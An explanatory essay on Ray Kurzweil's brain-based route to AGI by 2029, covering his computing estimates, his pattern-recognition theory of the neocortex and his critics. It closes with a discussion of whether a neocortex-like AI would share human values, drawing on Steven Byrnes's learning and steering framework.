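# Ray Kurzweil's plan to reach AGI by reverse-engineering the brain, and his case that it would be safe

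## What did Kurzweil propose, and how did he reach the date 2029?

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor and writer who forecasts that machines will match human intelligence by 2029. His field is pattern recognition, in which computers pick out letters, spoken words and other regularities in raw data. According to a profile in Time magazine, he built the first print-to-speech reading machine for the blind and later worked on speech recognition and music synthesizers. He joined Google in 2012, the year he published *How to Create a Mind*. His plan for human-level AI and most of the arithmetic behind the date come from an earlier book, *The Singularity Is Near* (2005).

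Kurzweil forecasts what is now usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that matches people across the full range of mental work. In 2005 he called it "strong AI", and his standard was high. A machine would also have to match people in musical and artistic talent, creativity, moving about in the world and responding properly to other people's emotions.

### The plan

Kurzweil proposed to reach AGI by reverse-engineering the brain, which means finding out how it processes information so that computers can use the same methods. He reasoned that the brain gives engineers a working example of intelligence, and that only poor instruments keep them from studying it. He described the brain as a collection of several hundred specialised regions. For each region, researchers would scan enough to learn its basic wiring pattern, work out how each type of neuron in it behaves,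 and write a mathematical model that does the same job. They could then improve the model and run it on electronics, which he estimated to be about a million times faster than the signalling between neurons.

Lloyd Watts, an auditory researcher, had already built such a model of part of the hearing system by 2005. He used data on neuron types and their connections to write a program with five parallel processing paths that located and identified sounds in real time. Kurzweil expected models of the other brain regions to follow. He also pointed out that machines, unlike people, can copy what they have learned. One of his companies spent years training a single computer on thousands of hours of speech, and any other computer could then load the result in seconds.

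Whole brain emulation, also known as uploading, means simulating one particular brain in enough detail to reproduce that person's mind, whereas reverse-engineering needs only the brain's general design. Kurzweil wants to do both. He told *Rolling Stone* that people are in effect software with no backup copy, so the mind is lost when the body fails. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) mentions this remark in connection with his father's early death.

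"Emulation" has a strict meaning in neuroscience. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term for a model that reproduces the brain's internal chain of causes at a chosen level of detail, and uses "simulation" for a model that only has to match the brain's outputs. Kurzweil's regional models fall between the two, because they must work by the brain's methods but can leave out most of the biology.

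### How much computing a brain does

Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power, in calculations per second (cps), to predict when hardware would be good enough. He took the computing power needed by existing software imitations of parts of the nervous system and scaled it up to the whole brain.

Kurzweil based one estimate of the brain's computing power on the retina, whose image-processing layer detects edges and movements about ten million times a second. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated from his experience with robot vision that a computer needs about a hundred instructions for each detection, or 10⁹ instructions a second. The whole brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the 0.02 grams of neurons in that layer. Scaling up by weight gives 7.5 × 10¹³ instructions a second for the whole brain, or roughly 10¹⁴.

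Watts's work also led to an estimate of about 10¹⁴ cps for the whole brain. He estimated that locating sounds as well as a person does takes 10¹¹ cps, and the regions responsible hold at least 0.1% of the brain's neurons. A University of Texas simulation of 10⁴ neurons in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement, used 10⁸ cps, or 10⁴ cps per neuron. At that rate, simulating the brain's 10¹¹ neurons would take 10¹⁵ cps. Kurzweil adopted 10¹⁶ cps to be conservative.

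Kurzweil used a higher estimate for uploading. The brain's 10¹¹ neurons have about a thousand connections each, or 10¹⁴ in total. A connection resets in five milliseconds, so it can act about 200 times a second, which gives about 10¹⁶ events per second across the brain. Models of single neurons suggested that each event requires a thousand calculations. This brings the total to 10¹⁹ cps, which Kurzweil treated as an upper bound.

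All three of the lower estimates start from circuits for seeing, hearing or moving. They rest on the assumption that a gram of tissue, or a neuron, needs about as much computation for planning or conversation, which nobody could check without a working model of the circuits that handle those tasks. Later figures are still fairly close to Kurzweil's. Zanichelli and colleagues put a simulated mouse neuron at between 0.3 and 4 million operations a second. At that rate, 10¹¹ human neurons would need between 3 × 10¹⁶ and 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, which is above his working figure and well below his ceiling. The bigger problem may be that he measured the requirement in calculations per second. Zanichelli and colleagues find that memory and the speed of the links between processors, rather than raw calculation, are now the main hardware bottlenecks for simulations on the scale of a mammal's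 brain.

### From the estimate to the dates

The dates rest on what Kurzweil calls the law of accelerating returns. He claims that the price-performance of information technology grows exponentially, and that when one technology reaches its limits, another takes over and the growth continues. He counted five such technologies in computing so far: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits. He expected three-dimensional circuits to be the sixth. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he blamed bad forecasts on people's habit of assuming that progress continues at a constant rate. He expected the twenty-first century to produce roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate.

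On a curve like that, even a big mistake about the brain would cause little delay. Kurzweil reckoned that if the estimate were too low by a factor of a million, the hardware would arrive about fifteen years late.

A personal computer in 2005 ran at a little over 10⁹ calculations per second (cps). Kurzweil projected that general-purpose chips would reach 10¹⁶ cps for $1,000 by 2025. He moved that date up to about 2020 by counting on chips designed for one repetitive job, which he thought could save eight years, and on the idle capacity of other people's computers on the Internet. He expected supercomputers to reach 10¹⁶ cps early in the 2010s, and they did. In *How to Create a Mind*, he put IBM's Sequoia, the fastest machine of 2012, at about that speed. By then he had also gone back to 10¹⁴ cps as his best estimate for the brain, which lowered the hardware target.

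Kurzweil reached 2029 by estimating that the software would take about a decade longer than the $1,000 hardware. In *So what is the singularity?*, Kurzweil (2005) gave a looser date, predicting that machines would match human intelligence "within a quarter century". He argued that the resolution of brain scanning was doubling about every year, that databases of brain data were growing at a similar rate, and that working models followed not far behind the data. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction of the argument by a group that studies AI forecasts, shows that he expects software to improve fast but never measures its progress in years or compares it with the hardware. The extra decade is therefore a judgement rather than a calculation like the hardware date, which is itself generous.

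Kurzweil uses the word Singularity for a later, profound change in human capability, which he dates to 2045. He projects that by the early 2030s $1,000 will buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second (cps) and the world will spend $10¹² a year on computing, so each year's new machines will add at least 10²⁶ cps. Ten billion human brains at 10¹⁶ cps each have the same total capacity, so the world would be adding the equivalent of all human brainpower every year. Kurzweil doesn't count this as the Singularity. He places that in the mid-2040s, when he expects $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ cps and a year's production to be a billion times the capacity of all human brains. AI Impacts found no reason why the disruption should hold off until the factor reaches a billion, and it is hard to think of one. The date 2029 doesn't depend on this part of the calculation.

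### Does a short genome mean a simple brain?

Kurzweil took the small size of the genome as a reason to think that people could understand the brain within a few decades. Human DNA holds about 800 million bytes of information. Much of it is repetition, and he estimated that compression would shrink it to between 30 and 100 million bytes, less than the Microsoft Word of the time. Slightly more than half of that describes the brain. An adult brain holds about 10¹⁸ bits (10⁴ bits for each of 10¹⁴ connections), roughly a billion times what the genome contains. The genes therefore can't list every connection. They must specify patterns, such as the basic circuit of the cerebellum, which is described once in the genome and repeated billions of times in the tissue, while chance and experience determine the remaining details.

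The biologist PZ Myers attacked this argument in 2010, in a piece Gizmodo ran as *Ray Kurzweil does not understand the brain*. He objected that the genome is a kit of molecular tools with some conditional logic attached, not a design for a brain. The brain takes shape during development, as cells act on one another in ways that biologists mostly don't yet understand, and he argued that anyone starting from the genome would have to simulate all of those interactions. Kurzweil answered that he had never proposed to derive the brain's design from the genome. He was using the genome's size to limit how complicated the design could be, and he expected researchers to discover the design itself by studying brains. He added that he had predicted the work would take two decades, not one as Myers had reported. Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, replied that the number of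 decades made no difference, since Kurzweil had no basis for any date beyond his faith in exponential growth. Myers also argued that neurons differ from one another in important ways that the genome doesn't specify.

Kurzweil is right on the narrow point that if the brain's design information is small, much of the brain must be repetition, learning or noise, and a modeller can hope to ignore some of it. But a short design can still be hard to work out from what it produces. A few lines of code can generate a stream of numbers that no one, given only the numbers, can trace back to the code. Kurzweil's plan requires working in the same difficult direction, from the finished brain back to its methods. The amount of information in the genome gives him grounds to believe that a compact description of the brain exists, but it doesn't help anyone find that description or estimate when it will be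 found.

### The complexity brake

In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves disputed Kurzweil's timetable in "The Singularity Isn't Near", an article in *MIT Technology Review*. They agreed with him that hardware alone would not be enough. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they considered three ways to get the software: understand the brain scientifically, duplicate it from scans, or build something equivalent from scratch. They thought all three were unlikely to succeed by 2045.

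Their main reason was what they called the complexity brake. They argued that as scientists go deeper into a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories, so progress slows where Kurzweil expects it to speed up. In a passage Kling quotes in *The Complexity Brake*, they applied this to neuroscience, writing that a computer has billions of identical transistors in regular rows, but evolution and the environment have separately refined "every individual structure and neural circuit" in the brain. In the extracts collected in *Existential risk from AI*, they also described scientific progress as irregular, with long stretches of grinding laboratory work between unpredictable insights.

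Duplicating the brain from scans fails for a related reason. They observed that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not explain how the bird flies, because one would still have to know how the parts work together. The analogy also appears in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*.

Kurzweil (2011) replied a week later in *Kurzweil responds*. He complained that Allen seemed not to have read *The Singularity Is Near*, since Allen cited only the 2001 essay. He then returned to his argument from the genome, that a brain with a separate design for every circuit would need far more information than the genes can carry. He had given the same answer in 2005 to the zoologist Thomas Ray, who thought the brain was equivalent to billions of lines of code.

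Kurzweil returned to the dispute in 2012, this time over software. Allen had called Watson, the IBM program that beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, brittle and unable to generalise. Kurzweil replied that one could say much the same of people. As evidence that software also improves exponentially, he cited a report to the US president about a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and methods of 1988. By 2003 it took about a minute, which was 43 million times faster. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms a factor of 43,000.

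The genome reply weakens the claim that evolution tuned each circuit individually, because DNA can't hold that much information. But it doesn't address the information that comes from the environment, which by Kurzweil's own figures is most of the information in an adult brain. The planning example is weaker because it concerns a mathematically precise problem with a recognizable right answer, so it doesn't show how fast neuroscientists can come to understand the cortex. AI Impacts judged that neither side could settle the dispute without better measures of progress in brain science.

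### What became of the brain-scanning forecasts

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the data rate of neural recordings, measured as the number of neurons times the sampling rate, has grown about a hundredfold since 2008. That growth is exponential, as Kurzweil predicted, but over seventeen years it amounts to one doubling every two and a half years, while he predicted that scanning resolution would double every year. The comparison is rough because data rate and resolution are different quantities. But if the recording figure is close to typical, progress that he expected in twenty years would take about fifty.

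His most specific forecast was that billions of nanobots, robots the size of blood cells, would travel through the brain's capillaries during the 2020s and record the activity of neurons from close by. He called this a conservative projection, but by 2012 he had moved his forecast for devices of that size to the 2030s. No such machines exist at the end of 2026, and the recording methods that Zanichelli and colleagues survey developed from those in use in 2005: electrodes, ultrasound, brain scanners and light microscopes. None of them has yet recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once while distinguishing each cell. The best results are about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half of the nervous system in the worm *C. elegans*.

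Kurzweil also expected detailed models of all the brain's several hundred regions within twenty years, by about 2025. The wiring diagrams, or connectomes, that might support such models exist only for very small animals. In September 2026, *See a map of the male fruit fly brain* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presented a connectome by Google, the HHMI Janelia research campus and partners that covers a male fly's brain and central nervous system. In mice, the largest densely reconstructed piece is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons. The largest human piece is also about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain. By the time of the 2025 survey, researchers had fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 identified cells.

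Simulation has advanced furthest for brains that have been completely mapped. Models of the whole fly brain correctly predict how some neurons respond during feeding and grooming. Teams have also used large computers to run simulations near the scale of a human brain, but these used simplified neurons and were meant to test feasibility.

Kurzweil expected a few good samples of each brain region to reveal how it works, and never said that reverse-engineering needed a complete connectome. But Zanichelli and colleagues describe that step from structure to function as unsolved, and add that nobody yet knows which biological details a faithful model has to include. Allen and Greaves's bird was a good analogy, and their forecast about the neuroscience has held up much better than Kurzweil's.

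### AI in 2026 and the test for 2029

AI has meanwhile advanced a long way without models of the brain's regions. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (October 2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of them. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic (November 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. The same model, using tools, scored 74.2% on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a collection of very hard questions from many disciplines. The top score was 8% when Phan and colleagues (January 2025) introduced the test.

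In 2012, Kurzweil predicted that AI would match people by 2029 "in all of the ways in which humans are now superior". A system that falls short on more than half of a set of freelance jobs has not met that standard. But with three years left and scores rising this fast, the date looks far more reasonable than the neuroscience he expected to produce such an AI.

He also committed himself to a narrower test in 2002, when he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. In that test, judges question people and a machine by text and try to tell them apart. The rules in *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) are much stricter than those of the casual versions that make headlines. Each of three judges interviews the computer and three humans for two hours apiece, and ranks the four from least to most human. To pass, the computer must both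 convince at least two judges that it is human and earn a median rank equal to or better than that of at least two of the three people.

Kurzweil has complained about premature announcements that a computer has passed the test, and maintains that with the right rules it is the correct measure of human-level intelligence. The test is narrower than his own definition of human intelligence, which in 2005 included skill at moving through the physical world. Candidates only exchange typed messages, so a computer could win him the bet without showing that skill.

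## How does his theory say the neocortex works, and did AI come from it?

By 2012 Kurzweil believed he knew, at least in outline, how the neocortex works. This is the folded outer layer of the mammalian brain, and he believes it handles perception, memory, language and reasoning. In people it is about 2.5 millimetres thick and makes up about 80% of the brain's weight. In *How to Create a Mind* he called his account the pattern recognition theory of mind (PRTM). He thinks the neocortex consists of one small circuit repeated about 300 million times, with each copy recognizing a single pattern.

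### Three hundred million recognizers

Kurzweil starts from the cortical column, a piece of tissue about two millimetres high and half a millimetre wide. The human neocortex has about 500,000 columns with 60,000 neurons each, or 30 billion neurons in all. He guesses that a recognizer takes about 100 neurons. A column would then hold 600 recognizers, and the whole neocortex 300 million.

He checks this figure against an estimate of how much people know. A chess master or a medical specialist has learned about 100,000 chunks of knowledge, and the brain stores each about 100 times, which makes 10 million patterns. General professional knowledge raises the total to between 30 and 50 million, and common sense raises it well past 100 million. Skilled actions are also patterns, and including them brings his estimate to the low hundreds of millions.

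The match between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because Kurzweil himself says that a new pattern has fewer than ten copies and a familiar one has several thousand. A million distinct patterns would need 10 million recognizers at ten copies each, but a billion at a thousand each.

### From strokes to a word

Each recognizer has several inputs, a threshold and one output. The inputs come from recognizers for simpler patterns, and the output goes to recognizers for larger patterns that contain this one. Kurzweil uses the printed word APPLE as his example. The lowest recognizers respond to single strokes. Two slanting lines that meet at the top, together with a crossbar, trigger a recognizer for the letter A. Recognizers for A, P, L and E feed a recognizer for APPLE. The A recognizers also feed the one for PEAR, so the brain needn't store the letter's shape again for each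 word. Recognizers for ideas such as irony and envy are several dozen levels further up. These levels exist only in the connections, because the recognizers lie side by side in a sheet one recognizer thick.

Each input has a weight that reflects its importance, so a recognizer can fire even when an unimportant input is missing. Signals travel both up and down, and Kurzweil thinks more go down. After someone reads A, P, P and L, the APPLE recognizer sends a signal that lowers the threshold of the E recognizers.

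An example with invented numbers shows how this helps with a partly hidden letter. Suppose an E recognizer gives the upright stroke a weight of 0.4 and each of the three bars 0.2, and that it fires at 0.9. If a smudge covers the bottom bar, the total is only 0.8. But if the signal from above lowers the threshold to 0.7, the recognizer fires and the reader sees an E. The visible strokes also form an F, but no word begins with APPLF. The theory includes inhibitory signals that raise the threshold of a recognizer whose pattern doesn't suit the context, as the F recognizer's doesn't here. This process can cause occasional mistakes, since the same reader would probably see APPLE even if the printer had set an F.

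Besides a weight for each input, the recognizer stores the input's expected size and how much that size tends to vary. In speech, size means duration. The vowels in "step" and "steep" are easy to confuse by their sound, but the vowel in "steep" lasts longer and speakers can stretch it, which they can't do with a *t*. In print, size includes relative size, such as the dot on an *i* being smaller than the stroke below it. The recognizer uses the inputs, their weights and this size information to calculate the probability that its pattern is present.

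Kurzweil estimates that each level takes between a few hundredths and a few tenths of a second. Neurons are slow, but all the recognizers work at the same time, so a person can identify a face in about a tenth of a second.

### How the hierarchy fills up

A newborn's neocortex has recognizers but very few patterns. When no level can recognize an input, the brain stores it in a spare recognizer and links it to the simpler patterns that make it up. The brain stores many copies of important patterns. Kurzweil thinks it stores a loved one's face thousands of times, from different angles and in different light, which is one reason people recognize the face so easily.

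Copies use up space, however. Kurzweil compares sharing out recognizers to linear programming, a mathematical method for allocating limited resources. Once a common pattern has enough copies, further encounters leave no lasting memory, so he remembers almost nothing of his daily walk. Memories fade when the brain reassigns their recognizers to other patterns.

People can learn only one or two levels of the hierarchy at a time. Babies struggle with basic shapes before they learn anything more abstract, and Kurzweil found the same limit in his software.

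He also holds that genes fix the wiring inside each recognizer, and that learning changes only the connections between recognizers. The strength of a connection could easily represent an input's importance. But if nothing inside the recognizer can change, it is harder to see where the neocortex would store an input's expected duration and how much that duration varies.

### Does the cortex repeat one circuit?

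Kurzweil told O'Keefe in *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?* (2013) that all of the neocortex runs the same algorithm, or as he put it, "neocortex is neocortex." He said this went against the spirit of much neuroscience, which assigns different algorithms to different regions. The idea comes from the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle, who observed in 1978 that the neocortex looks remarkably similar throughout and proposed that it repeats a single mechanism.

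For Kurzweil, the most powerful evidence is that one brain region can do another's work. In 2011 Marina Bedny and colleagues studied people born blind and found that their left visual cortex, which normally handles edges and shapes, behaved much like the classic language regions. He argues that if tissue that evolved for seeing can process sentences, both tasks must use essentially the same method.

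Tamar Makin and John Krakauer dispute this reading in *Against cortical reorganisation* (2023). They re-examined the classic cases, including blindness, and concluded that regions don't take on new kinds of computation and that experience instead strengthens abilities their circuits already had. On that account, the visual cortex of a blind person shows that regions overlap in what they can do, which is a much weaker claim than that they all run the same algorithm.

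Kurzweil also relied on two studies of brain wiring that appeared while he was writing. In one, published in 2011, Henry Markram and colleagues described small groups of neurons whose connections were so predictable that experience seemed to have little effect on them. Markram compared the groups to Lego bricks that the brain combines into memories. Each group contained a few dozen neurons in one layer of the cortex, and Kurzweil scaled this up to about 100 neurons across all six layers. The study used rats, so going from its results to a universal human module is a large extrapolation.

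The other study, by Van Wedeen and colleagues in March 2012, used magnetic resonance imaging to trace the brain's fibre pathways and found that they cross at right angles, like the streets of Manhattan. Kurzweil took this grid as a set of ready-made connections that recognizers could hook up to. Marco Catani and colleagues replied in *Science* the same year that the grid was probably an artefact of the imaging method. Even if the grid is real, the method can't pick out links between groups of 100 neurons, because it shows only large bundles of fibres.

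More recent work has found a common plan with a lot of local variation. Jorstad and colleagues (2023) compared gene activity in single cells from eight areas of the human cortex. The same 24 broad classes of cell appeared throughout, but the proportions of excitatory neurons varied substantially, and the primary visual cortex had specialised inhibitory cells. Ding and colleagues (2025) studied the reconstructed cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex and found that neurons with similar responses tend to connect to one another, both within and between areas. This is a general wiring rule rather than a repeated module, and they examined only visual areas.

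Kurzweil allows for variation between regions. He thinks evolution has tuned each region to its usual work, and he compares this with his own products. His software for recognizing speech and his software for reading printed letters could each do the other's job, but less well. The evidence fits this modest version of his claim fairly well, but it doesn't establish that the 100-neuron recognizer exists.

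### The mathematics he brought from speech recognition

Kurzweil says a recognizer could best calculate its probability with a hidden Markov model, a statistical technique he had used for speech. Such a model starts from a sequence of measurements, such as the sound frequencies in successive hundredths of a second. It infers the hidden states behind them, such as the speech sounds that the speaker intended. It needs the probability that each state follows another and the probability that each state produces a given measurement. For measurements *x* and states *z*, the probability of the whole sequence is

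P(x, z) = ∏ P(zₜ | zₜ₋₁) × P(xₜ | zₜ)

where the product runs over all the time steps. The program looks for the states that make this number as large as possible. Duration comes in through the chance that a state follows itself. If that chance is 0.9, the state lasts ten steps on average, and if it is 0.5, two steps.

In a hierarchical hidden Markov model, a state can contain a smaller model, so a word contains speech sounds and each speech sound contains patterns of frequencies. Kurzweil and his colleagues used such models in the 1980s and 1990s, and their programs learned most of the probabilities from recordings. Like the PRTM, these models have ordered lists of simpler patterns, learned numbers for each item and a tolerance for gaps. But Kurzweil conceded that most of these programs had fairly fixed connections, while the brain builds its own hierarchy.

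In a 2013 letter to The New York Review of Books, the Cambridge neuroscientist Joe Herbert accused Kurzweil of confusing analogues with homologues. In biology, the wings of a bird and a fly are analogues because they do the same job but evolved separately. Herbert argued that computers and brains may likewise both recognize patterns but do it differently, so this similarity is poor evidence that they work the same way inside.

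### What the reviewers objected to

Several reviewers suspected that Kurzweil's theory of the brain described his own software. Gary Marcus, a psychologist then at New York University, argued in the *New Yorker* in November 2012 that Kurzweil had reverse-engineered his companies' programs. The philosopher Colin McGinn noticed the resemblance between the theory and the software in a passage of his review, which Berfrois reprinted as *Mind Out*. Raymond Tallis, a philosopher and former physician, called the resemblance "a happy coincidence" in *Delusions of a “besotted technophile”* (Prospect, 2013).

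Kurzweil more or less admits the connection, writing that his speech technique had "substantially all of the attributes" of the PRTM. The theory's size parameters came directly from his speech work. In the 1980s, linguists told his team that duration wasn't important, and the program the team built on that advice did poorly. When the team put duration back in, the program performed much better. This is good evidence about what a speech recognizer needs, but only indirect evidence about how neurons work.

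The general idea is older than his companies, though. Scientific American's *On TV, Ray Kurzweil Tells Me How to Build a Brain* traces it to a paper he wrote at 14, which proposed that the brain is essentially a pattern recognizer.

Marcus also thought little in the theory was new except its name. He compared it to the neocognitron, a layered model of vision from 1980, and to the work of Jeff Hawkins, the inventor of the PalmPilot, who had published a hierarchical theory of the cortex with Dileep George. Kurzweil credits Hawkins and George in the book and claims two main differences. Hawkins treats every pattern as a sequence in time, while Kurzweil also allows order in space or between ideas, and Hawkins's model has no size parameters. Both differences are refinements of a shared theory. Marcus wanted a working program as proof, and in *Gary Marcus on AI*, an interview with Danaylov (2012),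 he said the best route to AI was to combine neuroscience and psychology.

McGinn and Tallis also objected to the theory's scope. McGinn accepted that pattern recognition might explain perception, but found nothing in the theory about emotion, imagination, intention or pain. Edward Feser, writing in First Things (*Kurzweil's Phantasms*), drew an old distinction between a mental image of a triangle and the concept of a triangle, and complained that Kurzweil had overlooked concepts altogether.

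Kurzweil means more by "pattern" than these critics suggest. His recognizers also learn, predict and start actions, and their lists can include conditional steps, such as fetching a new tube of toothpaste if the old one is empty. He describes deliberate thought as stepping through such lists, and metaphor as applying the changes learned for one pattern to another. This sketches a partial answer to the objection about reasoning, but it does little to explain pain or mood. The term "pattern recognition" also explains less about each activity as he applies it to more of them.

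McGinn and Tallis also disliked Kurzweil's habit of writing as if bits of brain were people. Herbert disagreed, arguing in his letter that groups of neurons really do recognize things and that the brain generates the mind as wings enable flight. McGinn answered that wings enable a bird to fly but don't themselves fly. The complaint about Kurzweil's prose is fair, since he has recognizers shouting to one another, but his mechanism of weights and thresholds doesn't depend on the metaphor.

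### What he built at Google

Kurzweil planned to build the working program himself through a new company, Patterns, which would use hierarchical hidden Markov models to understand language (Laub 2012, *Book Review*). Its software would read Wikipedia and everything the user wrote, and offer answers before the user asked. Google hired him as a director of engineering the month after the book came out, according to The American Conservative's *Never Mind Humanity*.

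*How to Make a Mind* (Kurzweil, 2013) sets out a fuller design for a digital neocortex, Kurzweil's name for software that works the way the PRTM says the brain does. He would start with networks already trained on speech, print and grammar. The system would then read the same documents repeatedly, gaining one level of understanding each time. A separate module would search the system's ideas for contradictions and try to resolve them, an ability he thinks the human brain lacks.

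His Google team took a quite different approach in a 2017 paper by Henderson and colleagues, including Kurzweil. It described a new version of Smart Reply, the feature that suggests short answers to emails. A neural network, a set of simple units joined by adjustable weights, turned each message into a list of numbers. A second network did the same for possible replies. The program multiplied the two lists item by item, added up the results and suggested the replies with the highest totals. It matched the quality of Google's earlier version with a small fraction of the computing.

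Cer and colleagues, again including Kurzweil, published the Universal Sentence Encoder in 2018. It turns a sentence into 512 numbers that other programs can use to compare meanings. One version uses a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Another, which needs less computation, averages the numbers for the individual words and passes the result through an ordinary network. Neither Smart Reply nor the encoder uses hidden Markov models or anything like a 100-neuron recognizer, though Kurzweil and his colleague Brian Strope presented Smart Reply as hierarchical, with modules that handle stretches of language of different lengths.

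In 2012 Kurzweil had a low opinion of neural networks, but in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) he presents deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, as a way to recreate the powers of the neocortex. He says deep learning succeeded late because the price of computing had to fall before such networks became practical. He lists contextual memory, common sense and social interaction as the main abilities still missing.

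### In what sense modern AI is brain-inspired

Today's models loosely resemble the brain. They consist of many simple units in layers, they learn by adjusting connections, and their upper layers tend to represent more abstract things than their lower ones. Language models also learn by predicting the next piece of text, much as Kurzweil's recognizer for the word APPLE predicts an E after A-P-P-L. The computer scientist Simson Garfinkel mocked the 2012 plan as building something that can learn and then giving it things to learn, but that is a fair description of what later worked. The success of one general method on text, images and sound also supports Kurzweil's bet that intelligence doesn't need a separate algorithm for each ability, whether or not the cortex uses a single algorithm.

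These networks differ from his theory in the details. Engineers train them by backpropagation, which measures the error in the output and adjusts the weights in every layer to reduce it. All the levels learn together, whereas Kurzweil thought only one or two could learn at a time. His rule seemed to gain support in 2006, when Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues got deep networks to work by training them one layer at a time, but researchers later found this unnecessary. A transformer also lacks the downward signals that, in his theory, lower a threshold during reading. Information passes from the lower layers to the upper ones, and the only feedback comes when each word the model writes becomes part of its input.

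Strictly speaking, AI is brain-derived only if it came from reverse-engineering the brain, as Kurzweil planned. Some computer vision comes close. Kunihiko Fukushima based the neocognitron on findings about the visual cortex of cats, and it was a forerunner of the networks that greatly improved image recognition. Kurzweil points to MobilEye, a collision warning system in Volvo and BMW cars that draws partly on Tomaso Poggio's model of visual processing in the brain. The transformer has no comparable origin in neuroscience. Google researchers introduced it in 2017 for machine translation, and they designed it to process all the words of a sentence in parallel because that made training faster on the available chips.

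## Would a machine copied from the neocortex share human values?

One reason to expect an AGI built on Kurzweil's plan to be safe is that it would resemble people. It would think by the methods of the human neocortex and learn from human books, conversation and culture. Anyone who accepts both premises may easily conclude that it would come to hold human values, as a child does.

That conclusion also depends on a premise people seldom state, that whatever thinks like a person and learns from people will care about the same things. But someone can understand a value without holding it. A historian may explain the code of honour behind duelling in detail and feel no urge to fight. Kurzweil's own 2012 account of the brain gives good reasons to expect that a machine copied from the neocortex alone would understand human values without sharing them.

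### The old brain supplies the goals

In *How to Create a Mind*, Kurzweil contrasts the neocortex with the "old brain", his name for the parts that existed before mammals did. Animals evolved systems of pleasure and fear that drove them to eat, reproduce and avoid predators, and these systems still motivate people. The neocortex finds ways to satisfy these drives and often transforms them, so that fear of a predator may become a wish to finish an assignment and impress the boss. The old brain also depends on the neocortex for judgement. For example, the amygdala, a region important in fear, can't determine by itself whether a stranger is a friend or a threat.

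Kurzweil describes experiments from the 1950s in which rats could press a lever to stimulate the nucleus accumbens, a small brain region that helps produce pleasure. They came to prefer the lever to food and sex, and eventually starved. The rats presumably still knew what food was, but it no longer motivated them.

In his chapter on love, Kurzweil compares prairie voles, which mate for life, with montane voles, which don't, though the two species are otherwise nearly identical. He attributes the difference to receptors for the hormones oxytocin and vasopressin, which he says only prairie voles have. (Biologists usually say that both species have the receptors, but in different parts of the brain.) He adds that people have far more neocortex, and that it now controls such behavior in them. Even so, two animals can apparently have much the same neocortex and form quite different attachments.

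Kurzweil also links moral judgement to spindle neurons, about 80,000 unusually large cells with long, irregular connections. They first appear at about four months and multiply between the ages of one and three, when children begin to deal with moral issues. The timing is weak evidence for this link, since children develop many other abilities at that age. But if he is right, a digital neocortex made only of similar pattern recognizers would lack something people use in moral judgement.

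Kurzweil writes that thinking takes place in the neocortex but feeling takes place in both the neocortex and the old brain, so anyone who wants to emulate human behaviour has to model both. For "human cognitive intelligence" alone, he thinks the neocortex is enough, and engineers can replace the old brain with goals that they assign. Watson's goal was to answer quiz questions, and later systems could aim to cure disease and relieve poverty. In this design, even a perfect copy of the neocortex wouldn't contain the goals, so someone would have to supply them separately.

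### "Better for whom?"

Kurzweil discusses the choice of goals in the last three paragraphs of his chapter on building a digital brain. He says the new brain needs a purpose and considers "contributing to a better world". Then he asks, "Better for whom?" The answer might be biological humans or all conscious beings, and if it is all conscious beings, someone would have to decide which beings are conscious. He leaves these questions open. Because he expects such machines to become far more able to change the world than unenhanced people, he concludes that "we will need to consider their moral education", and he suggests starting with the golden rule.

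The golden rule is to treat others as you would like them to treat you. It works fairly well among people because they mostly want and dread the same things. A machine without an old brain may not fear pain, death or humiliation. If it doesn't mind being deleted and restored from a backup, the rule gives it no reason to think that people mind dying. It could learn from books that they do, but then it would be following a different rule, which is to treat people as they want to be treated. It would also need a motive to follow either rule.

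In an interview with himself on the book's website, Kurzweil says that even a perfect emulation of the neocortex "wouldn't do anything useful without an education", and that AI will eventually need learning experiences as sophisticated as those of people. His example is Watson, which read 200 million pages in a matter of weeks. That kind of education supplies knowledge, but he and his critics disagree mainly about whether it could also supply a motive.

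### Learning and steering

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, has developed the objection in most detail. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, a series of posts he revised in January 2026, he divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, makes up more than 90% of the brain. Its output is useless at first and improves with experience. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, deep in the brain. It holds what the genome specifies, including reflexes and innate drives such as hunger, fear of heights and the social instincts.

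The steering subsystem guides learning through reward signals, which strengthen the thoughts and actions that lead to them. AI researchers call this reinforcement learning. Byrnes gives a simplified example in which a human and a squirrel have broadly similar learning methods in the cortex, but the human's brainstem rewards high social status and the squirrel's rewards burying nuts. As a result, they learn to do very different things.

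This resembles Kurzweil's division, but Byrnes rejects the label "old brain". He associates it with the triune brain theory of the 1960s and 1970s, which held that evolution added the neocortex on top of older layers, but the earliest vertebrates already had forerunners of all the layers half a billion years ago. Byrnes also puts the amygdala, hippocampus and cerebellum in the learning subsystem, while Kurzweil assigns them to the old brain. Scientific American's *Neuroquotes of the Month...Maybe the Year* quotes a review in which the neuroscientist Christof Koch mocked Kurzweil's anatomy. These corrections don't help Kurzweil with the problem of goals, because on both accounts the cortex gets its basic motives from elsewhere.

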